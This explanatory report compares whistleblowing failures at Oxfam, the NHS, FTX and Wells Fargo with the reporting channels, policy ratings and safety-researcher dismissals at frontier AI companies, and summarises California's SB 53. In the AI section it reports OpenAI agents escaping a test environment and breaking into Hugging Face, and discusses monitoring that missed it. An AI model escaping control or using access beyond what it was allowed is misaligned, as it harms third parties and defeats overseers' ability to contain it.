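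Oxfam nevertheless had a good reputation in this field. It often told the reviewers that an academic paper had described its arrangements as "best practice". Dyan Mazurana, who co-wrote the paper, told INEQE that she had asked around for agencies with the right policies and had not been able to look at individual cases. When she contacted other large agencies recommended to her, they asked her not to name them because their own practice was so poor. Oxfam may therefore have been better than its peers in 2017 while still handling cases badly.

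Oxfam says it has since introduced an independent and confidential whistleblowing hotline in five languages and trained more than 100 staff to investigate allegations. The training may be more important than the hotline, because in 2011 the allegations did reach headquarters.

### The English health service added a new person to talk to

The review of the English health service began with worries about its reporting culture in general. The government asked Robert Francis, a senior barrister, to find out how NHS staff could feel safe to speak up about patient safety. The government's *Freedom to Speak up consultation* refers to wards and weaker institutions whose cultures let people avoid facing problems.

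Francis published his report in February 2015. More than 600 people had described their experiences to the review, and over 19,000 staff had answered an online survey, according to the Academy for Healthcare Science's summary, *Action needed to help NHS staff speak up on safety concerns*. Francis concluded that the NHS deterred staff from raising concerns and that those who did could face "shocking consequences". People with bad experiences had more reason to contribute, so the evidence can't show how common such treatment was.

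One of his remedies was to appoint guardians in each NHS organisation, whom staff can approach with a concern. There are now more than 1,300. They received 7,087 cases in the year to March 2018, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data 25 26 Reference tables* (2026), and over 38,000 in the year to March 2025.

Cases rose by 18.6% in the last of those years alone. In the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), a minister found it encouraging that the percentage reporting detriment, meaning harm for having spoken up, had stayed low and stable. But if the percentage was the same in both years, the number of people reporting detriment also rose by 18.6%. At 3%, for example, it would have gone from about 960 to 1,140. The percentage also leaves out staff who were too frightened to approach a guardian.

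The rise in cases probably reflects some growth in trust, since workers still view the guardians positively. However, the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) also reports declining confidence that organisations will address concerns. Staff may be going to guardians because their managers ignored them. If so, the rise would suggest that the ordinary route of reporting to a manager is failing. It would help to know how many had already told a manager, and what the manager did.

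These trends will soon be harder to follow. The National Guardian's Office, which collects the figures, announced in its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026) that it is closing after a government-commissioned review. Its responsibilities are moving to the organisations that employ the guardians, with oversight by the health regulator, the Care Quality Commission. The office's final report covers only half a year of data. Unless the regulator insists on publication, a hospital whose guardian hears many complaints will have more influence over whether outsiders see the number.

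### FTX paid reporters and did not investigate

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose executives misused customers' money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving 25 years in prison for fraud. After the company went bankrupt, a court appointed the former prosecutor Robert Cleary to examine what earlier investigations had found. The whistleblower findings in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024) come mostly from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which worked for the bankrupt company.

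Because FTX kept no record of employee complaints, Quinn Emanuel reviewed every severance agreement and looked into why each person had left. It found settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers, and most of the money went to five people who had alleged systemic wrongdoing. It concluded that the company's lawyers had settled these claims without properly investigating them.

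One of the seven whistleblowers alleged market manipulation and insider trading after less than two months at FTX's American exchange, on an annual salary of $200,000. FTX paid the whistleblower $1.8 million, nine times that salary, and then hired their lawyer for general legal advice. That lawyer would probably have had to turn away any later employee with a complaint against FTX.

Another whistleblower, an executive, wrote to Bankman-Fried and two senior colleagues that the company had misled regulators and investors. One of the recipients, the lawyer Daniel Friedberg, told the executive that the letter was a mistake and suggested apologising to Bankman-Fried, according to The Block's *FTX Group paid $25 million to settle whistleblowers' claims* (2024). The executive resigned in September 2022 and settled for more than $16 million. The bankrupt company later sued Friedberg, partly over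 his handling of whistleblowers, and the case was still pending when Cleary reported.

Some of the complaints came close to describing the central fraud. The allegations included mixing customers' money with the company's, according to DL News' *FTX paid $25m to whistleblowers before bankruptcy*. Customers learned the truth only in November 2022, when FTX stopped withdrawals and collapsed.

Paying employees who report misconduct can hide it more effectively than punishing them. An employee who loses her job may sue or go to a journalist, while one who receives a large settlement has a reason to stay quiet even if no contract requires it. The $1.8 million payment was about 13 times the roughly $140,000 that whistleblowers in the study of False Claims Act cases could expect as a reward. Few employees would turn down that much to pursue an uncertain case with a regulator.

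Paying off a whistleblower would also make the company look good in most of the data discussed so far. FTX had no hotline reports to count, and a survey question about retaliation might have missed a whistleblower who left with millions of dollars. The payments were the best evidence. An auditor who asked why a new employee with a $200,000 salary had received $1.8 million might have uncovered the complaint behind the payment.

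### What the inquiries found about the mission

The inquiries provide less support than one might expect for the idea that people who serve a good cause may excuse misconduct to protect it. This idea came from the famine relief example at the start of this subject.

The Charity Commission found that concern for Oxfam's reputation and donors had influenced what the charity disclosed. The Commission's summary of the inquiry does not describe anyone arguing that the aid work justified keeping quiet. In a foreword, the Commission's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote that no charity's mission is so important that it can put its reputation before the people it exists to protect. She was warning all charities, not making a finding about what Oxfam's managers had been thinking.

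The Directory of Social Change's *Rough Justice* calls most of the individual charges of mismanagement contestable and objects most strongly to some of the conclusions that the Commission's leaders promoted. This criticism casts little doubt on the basic facts, such as the emails that Oxfam did not give to the police, but it is another reason to separate the findings from the commentary.

Protecting donor relationships could still have a moral motive. A manager who fears that donors will leave may be thinking of the people their money feeds, or of the charity's size and his own position, and his emails might look the same either way. Commercial companies also worry about publicity, though they have no aid recipients to protect. In November 2013, a senior Wells Fargo executive wrote that she and her colleagues were trying to limit the damage from further dismissals, "hoping the LA Times story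 doesn't become national".

FTX's connection to a moral cause was its charitable giving, which included more than 1,200 donations, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post that quotes Cleary. Its known methods of dealing with whistleblowers were payments and, in one case, a suggestion to apologise. An organisation without a moral mission could use either method. Bankman-Fried's colleagues may have told themselves that the profits would do good, but the findings on whistleblowers are not evidence that they thought this way.

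The closest thing to a comparison between sectors comes from the NHS debate. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Whistleblowing guardians should be appointed within NHS organisations, Francis says* (2015), Cathy James, who ran the whistleblowing charity Public Concern at Work, said that health workers who raised concerns faced longer investigations, fewer resolutions and more formal sanctions than those in other sectors. Devotion to patients, steep hierarchies and professional bodies that can end a nurse's or doctor's career might all contribute to this. If the evidence came from people who had asked the charity for help, it would overrepresent cases that had already gone badly.

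Three organisations with a mission and two without are too few to show whether a mission makes reporting channels worse. The cases do show that a good cause is no substitute for a working channel, and that organisations can ignore their own staff with or without a mission.

### Where the reports stopped

The NHS review covered many employers, so it doesn't fit into a comparison of single organisations. The other four failed in overlapping ways.

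| | Who could block a report | What happened to the records | What happened to the people who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Leaders of the retail bank, who were responsible for the sales goals | Good records and regular totals, but little analysis of the cause | No pattern of retaliation found in an unfinished review |
| Boeing | Managers who could investigate their own chain of command | Concerns raised with managers often went unrecorded | Some described worse treatment and unwanted assignments |
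| Oxfam | The country director, who was among the accused | An incomplete register and missing files | Staff under investigation intimidated a witness |
| FTX | The chief executive and his lawyers | No record of complaints | Seven people received settlements |

Each organisation gave too much control to people with a stake in the outcome. A manager who sincerely believes he can handle a complaint himself may keep it from the board for as long as a guilty manager would. Wells Fargo's directors thought Tolstedt had probably withheld information so that she could fix the problem on her own terms, although she declined to be interviewed.

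An anonymous hotline does little about this if its reports go to the same manager. Sending reports about senior people directly to the board would help, but the board also needs to see the underlying numbers. In 2015, Wells Fargo's directors rightly asked about dismissals, but the answer they received left out most of them. They could have had someone outside the retail bank count the dismissals.

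Of the four organisations, only Wells Fargo had a report count that could have served as a warning. Boeing's count would have missed much of what employees told their managers, Oxfam's register was unreliable, and FTX had nothing to count. A low count at Boeing, Oxfam or FTX would not have been reassuring, as much because of poor record keeping as because of fear.

The internal channel did not reveal the whole problem in any of these cases. Newspapers exposed the misconduct at Wells Fargo and Oxfam, accidents revealed the dangers at Boeing, and FTX stopped withdrawals before internal reports had exposed the whole problem. These cases do not show how often internal channels work, because they include only organisations whose channels failed. Suppose 1,000 organisations have serious misconduct, and internal channels uncover and stop it in 900 of them before the public hears anything. If officials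 then investigate five of the other 100, all five inquiries will describe a channel that failed, much as they would if only 100 channels had worked.

To estimate the real failure rate, someone would have to examine organisations that had no scandal. INEQE declined to rank Oxfam against other aid charities because it could find no evidence on how well the others handled their cases. An auditor could take a random sample of organisations and search their severance agreements, as Quinn Emanuel did, to check whether each person had raised a concern before leaving. The auditor could also ask managers what staff had told them that never reached the official system. This would still miss people who told no one, but it would find many reports like those that these four organisations lost, ignored or paid to settle.

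## AI companies: their reporting channels and the staff who raised concerns

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and lawmakers call them frontier developers. Their researchers may notice a danger long before a regulator does, and it may not involve breaking any law. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI staff who raise concerns. OpenAI published the policy after a scandal over the contracts it gave to departing employees.

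### The 2024 exit agreements

A scandal broke in May 2024 over OpenAI's treatment of departing staff. The Information recounts that the company had required them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it, to keep their vested equity, which is the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That is about 15 times the ten-year loss of income estimated earlier for whistleblowers in False Claims Act cases.

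Former employees are normally freer to talk than current ones because the company can no longer fire them. OpenAI's agreements took away much of that freedom by putting past pay at risk. The public knows about Kokotajlo because he refused to sign, but anyone who signed had promised not to criticise the company, which made it hard to find out how many people the agreements kept quiet.

OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story and has since dropped the policy. The press coverage seems to have caused the change, since nobody has described an internal complaint that did.

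In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported that they asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation. The signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws cover people who report lawbreaking and many of the risks they feared were still legal.

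The signatories offered few specific allegations. Sherwood News noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in one article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. The letter doesn't show whether the signatories had little else to report or whether the confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more.

By July, anonymous whistleblowers had also complained about OpenAI to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. Five senators asked the company about its employee agreements and its procedures for raising safety concerns. In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, they also asked whether OpenAI itself had the whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation that it required of its suppliers.

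In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley asked what OpenAI had changed in its agreements so that staff could go to federal regulators without penalty, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The company published its three-page whistleblowing policy two months later.

Companies have since described their contracts in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In the published answers, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except where it and an employee had agreed not to criticise each other. It still had confidentiality clauses that could limit some public statements, but not reports to regulators or inside the company. Google DeepMind described similar limits, and Anthropic said it had no such restrictions.

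### What the written policies offer

The table below combines those survey answers with AIWI's reading of two newer policies, from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute did not publish any answers from Meta, so Meta's row relies on the institute's ratings.

| Company | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports | Route to the board | Covers dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A compliance team coordinates; legal, HR and an outside party are among the other recipients | Yes | Possible for AI safety concerns | Yes |
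| Anthropic (breaches of its scaling policy only) | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if they breach the scaling policy |
| Google DeepMind | Compliance, legal, HR, an ethics officer or an outside party | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Recipients include an outside provider | Yes | Partial | No specific protection found |
| xAI | Legal, HR or a manager | Yes, but with no technical safeguards specified | None listed | No |

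In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy with a 13-page one. The new policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as unsafe model outputs, gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and violations of the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules. Subject experts and senior leaders review these reports, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may also review them. A reporter should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, someone should check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

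Under the old policy, reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have defended the company if the reporter sued. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called this a major conflict of interest. The compliance team now has a larger role, but AIWI couldn't establish how independent it is of the lawyers and executives. The current policy also doesn't set out a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, or any way to appeal. An employee who thinks the chief executive is hiding a danger would have to trust the company to pass her report to the board, and at Wells Fargo and FTX the people in a position to pass the problem on did not do so.

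Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safety measures that more capable models require. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, the vendor whose records Stubben and Welch studied. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern Kaplan.

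That arrangement has a milder form of the same weakness as Boeing's. The officer presumably has a large say in how the company applies its scaling policy, so a claim that the company has broken it may reflect badly on him even if it doesn't name him. Sending those reports to the board as well would take very little effort.

Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not published. In the 2025 survey, it said these policies covered credible safety concerns even when no particular rule was broken, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public. Google DeepMind said its policy covered all the same categories. OpenAI selected all but misleading statements, though its newer policy may have changed this. xAI selected only violations of the law, so an xAI engineer who believed a lawful product was dangerous would have had no basis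 for a report under the policy as the company described it.

Google DeepMind also claimed the strongest deadlines of any company in the survey, promising to acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 and provide an outcome within 90, with the right to go to a regulator if it missed them. But the institute itself rated Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days, presumably because it could not find the promise in writing. AIWI lists Google DeepMind among the companies that have published their policies only in fragments or not at all, so employees have to take the deadlines on trust. Neither organisation rated Microsoft.

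None of these companies publishes how many reports it receives. AIWI says that if Anthropic released usage and outcome figures, it would be the first AI company to do so. Anthropic has informally shared some information about usage in a review of its scaling policy with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It has also committed to monitoring how well staff and managers comply with its whistleblowing policy, though not to publishing the results.

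### The ratings are highest for promises

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores companies from 0 to 10 on about 28 items in five groups. It predates both newer policies.

| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
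| Rules specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| How the company investigates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| How the company checks its own system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The top three overall scores are too close to rank the companies, so the scores in each row are more useful. The leading companies did well on stating that staff may report and that nobody may punish them for it, but badly on explaining what happens after a report. Every company scored 0 for letting reporters appeal, for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation, and for measuring whether the system works. Wells Fargo and Oxfam both received reports of misconduct and then mishandled them, so the two weakest rows probably deserve more weight than they have in the average.

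Some of the high scores also depend on information the public couldn't read. Anthropic got 0 for the accessibility of its policy and 10 for many of the protections in it, so those tens must at least partly reflect what the company told the institute.

AIWI had separately sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 policy, and found that the 2026 version fully or partly addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so the changes can't all be credited to AIWI. The new deadlines would also have raised OpenAI's score for acknowledging reports. But the company still doesn't commit to reporting regularly on the system's use to the board, staff or public.

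A good rating is weak evidence that a channel works. Soltes found broken links and dead email addresses at companies with respectable policies, and a rating can't show whether managers act on the reports they read. AIWI's transparency ratings cover only whether a company has published its policy, and AIWI warns that a published policy may still be ineffective.

Evidence from the staff themselves is missing. AIWI says many employees don't know that their company has a whistleblowing system until it is too late, but gives no figure. A survey asking AI researchers whether they could name the channel, and whether they would use it to report an executive, would be cheap. It would also be a better guide to whether a danger would come to light than another point on the policy scale. The survey would have to protect people's answers well, as the garment factory experiment showed.

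### How dangerous it is to report internally

AIWI urges AI staff to see a lawyer before they report anything serious internally. One of its reasons is that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who had first reported internally. It also cites research by Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, and colleagues, who put the share at over 90% across federal whistleblower laws.

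These percentages don't show that internal reporting is more dangerous. If 950 employees report inside their companies, 50 go straight to a regulator, and 10% of each group suffers retaliation, then internal reporters account for 95 of the 100 retaliation cases even though both groups face the same risk.

AIWI also notes that three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first. Like the Supreme Court's similar figure, this leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem. Counting them would lower the risk the figure seems to imply for people who report internally first, by an unknown amount.

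Internal reporting may well still be riskier, because an employer can't punish somebody for a report it never learns about, and a regulator often keeps the reporter's name confidential. AIWI's advice to see a lawyer first is sensible even if its statistics don't prove the point, particularly for an employee with a large sum in unvested shares.

### A safety executive and two ignored warnings

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch in the previous few weeks and had raised concerns about child safety. The company said that her dismissal was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she flatly denies.

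The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because objecting to risky launches is a large part of a safety executive's job. If she raised a serious concern every month, a dismissal for any reason would come within weeks of one. To judge whether this dismissal was retaliation, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct, and companies seldom disclose that. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, concede that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, but add that this uncertainty is itself a message to everyone still at the company.

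In the other case, staff did raise concerns. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of its report. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures.

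*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives more of the Times's findings. Staff said that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved. Outside security researchers had also found flaws that let them read employees' internal messages, and they said OpenAI at first dismissed their report. If so, the company was slow to act on warnings from outsiders as well as its own staff, and a report sent over its internal systems might not have stayed confidential.

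The employees' warning may look more convincing in hindsight than it did at the time. If staff at a large AI company send executives 50 worried emails a year, one of those emails will probably resemble whatever goes wrong next. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other warnings executives received, or how many of those were mistaken.

However, this warning was about monitoring, which does seem to have mattered. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 29 October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident. A monitor built after a breach has an advantage in detecting that breach, so the real margin might have been smaller, but even a few hours could have been enough to stop the agents. In their reported answer, the executives didn't dispute the concern and gave the release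 schedule as their reason for not acting on it.

The two employees knew whom to tell and weren't too frightened to do it, at least by email, so a better hotline or stronger anonymity would not have helped much. Their warning failed because nobody delayed the release. It may also be missing from any official count, because they wrote directly to executives, much as Boeing's workers often talked to their managers.

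### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the same week the Times published its report. Korbak was METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

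OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). A week later, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said its work required a high degree of trust, but it did not say publicly which information each person had mishandled.

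OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, on the encrypted app Signal. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The article adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. That case doesn't implicate the three researchers, but it would help to explain why the company was nervous about leaks.

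The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Their individual accounts differ a good deal:

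- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and he says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during an investigation without precedent.
- Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' written reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. He says he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
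- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, with permission. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source of a news story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and they say the story undermined their own work. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

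The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Balesni says he gave materials to outsiders, and Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her. The two sides disagree about whether the materials were still sensitive, whether anyone had authorised the contacts and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the company was making them up as it went along, at least for the Hugging Face investigation.

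A dated copy of the policies would settle part of this dispute, and so would the instructions that Balesni and Korbak received from their managers. The Signal chats would settle more, but if the messages have disappeared, neither side may be able to produce them. Without them, the researchers can't prove what they didn't send, and OpenAI can't prove a leak just by showing that someone turned on disappearing messages, which is an ordinary precaution.

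OpenAI also gave the same explanation for three quite different sets of events. That explanation could be true of one researcher but not another.

In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue that OpenAI promised to share information with outside evaluators and then fired people for sharing it. Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea less than three weeks before the dismissals. But a company can invite evaluators in and still object when staff decide for themselves what to send. A better criticism is that OpenAI seems to have left staff unsure which contacts it had approved. The researchers asked it to clarify this and to keep its commitment to outside auditors.

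It is also debatable whether the three count as whistleblowers. They describe their contacts with outside groups as ordinary work, not as reports of wrongdoing. Before the letter appeared, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy organisation LawAI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire them.

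### Questions from Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had been asking OpenAI about its security since August. He called the company's first reply insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs he requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). That reply, dated 31 August, also didn't mention the two employees' warnings, which became public a month later.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The lawmakers called the three "apparent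 whistleblowers", which assumes part of what they were asking OpenAI to explain.

The deadline was 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

Members of the minority party can't compel an answer to a letter. The Democrats won the midterm elections that November, but the new Congress had not yet met. California's attorney general has more power, and he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. If the subpoena covers the executives' emails, investigators could find out how many warnings there were and what happened to them, as investigators did at Wells Fargo.

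### Why colleagues may go quiet anyway

The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a stake in the claim, and only people who still work at OpenAI could confirm it. But the effect is plausible whichever account of the dismissals is true.

Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in unvested shares if OpenAI fired her, and she thinks raising a difficult safety concern carries a 1% chance of that. Her expected loss is $20,000. After the dismissals she raises her estimate to 3%, and the expected loss becomes $60,000. She might do this because she thinks the company retaliated, or because she fully believes OpenAI's statement but doesn't know which conversations would break the rules. A dismissal that wasn't retaliatory can therefore frighten her as much as one that was, if the explanation is vague.

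Clear rules would reduce this effect if the dismissals were justified. OpenAI could describe the prohibited conduct in general terms, without naming anyone, and give examples of permitted contact with evaluators. A statement that the dismissals weren't about safety can't reduce the effect, because a company that had retaliated would issue the same statement.

Some AI researchers are less vulnerable than this calculation suggests. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered them pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them great leverage over their employers. A researcher who can find an equally good job within a week has much less to fear than a shop assistant, although she could still lose her unvested shares. But most people at an AI company are not elite researchers,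 and someone who tests models on a temporary contract may see the same danger without having any of this protection.

Staff at these companies have spoken up. Curi reports that more than 1,000 people signed a petition on "pacing the frontier", and according to the three researchers' letter, 394 of them were OpenAI employees. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several people who still worked there endorsed his concerns. These dissenters appeal to their companies' cause, which includes safety, whereas the famine relief example suggested that devotion to a cause might keep people quiet. Korbak and his colleagues, for example, told those who remained at OpenAI to keep holding the company to its mission.

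Signing a petition is different from reporting a specific failure, however. Someone who signs alongside a thousand others doesn't stand out and reveals nothing confidential. An engineer who reports that her team skipped a test may be one of only three people who knew, in which case even an anonymous report does little to hide her. Staff could therefore debate policy openly while staying silent about particular incidents.

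Outsiders cannot estimate what share of the employees who noticed a problem reported it. Two employees' emails about monitoring became public, but the same newspaper coverage could result from very different reporting rates. If only those two had noticed the problem, the rate was 100%. If 40 people had noticed it and the other 38 kept quiet, it was 5%. If 20 of those 38 had also complained, in messages the Times never saw, it was 55%.

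Published counts would narrow this down, especially if a company separated AI safety reports from personnel complaints and gave the figures by quarter. AIWI also suggests tracking the share of anonymous reports as a sign of trust. Suppose OpenAI received 40 safety reports in the quarter before the dismissals, ten of them anonymous, and 20 in the quarter after, 15 of them anonymous. Named reports would have fallen from 30 to five. That would strongly suggest that people had become more frightened, although fewer incidents could explain some of the fall.

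Calculating the share of incidents that employees report would require a separate record of what had gone wrong. AI companies may be better placed than most to provide one, because their systems log what models do during tests. An outside evaluator could draw a random sample of serious incidents from those logs and check how many had been reported by an employee before the evaluator arrived.

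## Laws protecting whistleblowers at AI companies

American whistleblower laws for private companies mostly protect people who report a breach of the law. If an employee at an AI company reports that a legal test could go badly wrong, her employer may be free to fire her for it. California has passed a law that partly closes this gap, and members of Congress have proposed another.

### Dangers that break no law

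No broad US rule requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A listed company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it decides the incident is material, and every state has a law on data breaches. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell the public if no data leaked and no customer or investor suffered. The public will then find out only if the company volunteers the information or an insider reveals it.

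Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that the company's agents might break out of their test environment and warned a government body before the agents reached Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's is an exception.

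As a harder case, suppose a frontier developer hires an outside testing firm. One of the firm's evaluators learns that the developer is about to run hacking tests on a new model with an open internet connection and hardly any monitoring. No law forbids the tests. She tells a researcher she trusts at a nonprofit safety group. The developer finds out and threatens to drop the testing firm, which fires her to keep the work. She needs a law that covers people who don't work for the developer, dangers that aren't illegal, and reports to a private group.

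### Whom California's law covers

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets transparency rules for frontier developers and adds a whistleblower chapter to the state's Labor Code.

The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI was the only large one. Other companies have probably passed the calculation threshold since then, because training runs keep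 growing.

The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI sees a broad and a narrow reading of this definition. Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) if it leads to a loss of property, so on the broad reading an engineer who secures the company's servers is covered. On the narrow reading, only the safety team is covered, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide between the readings, but the engineer needs to know whether she is covered before she reports anything.

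Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including SB 53. Neither law covers contractors, though AI companies often use them to test models. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee.

### What they can report

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

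- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- escape the control of its developer or user

LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that hundreds might not either if they happened in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a human ordered doesn't count, however large. In New York, by contrast, a danger to one person can be enough.

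The act doesn't say how probable a harm must be to count as a "material" risk. Suppose a safety researcher thinks a test has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing an agent that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, which is surely worth raising, but she can't tell from the act whether a court would consider a risk that small material.

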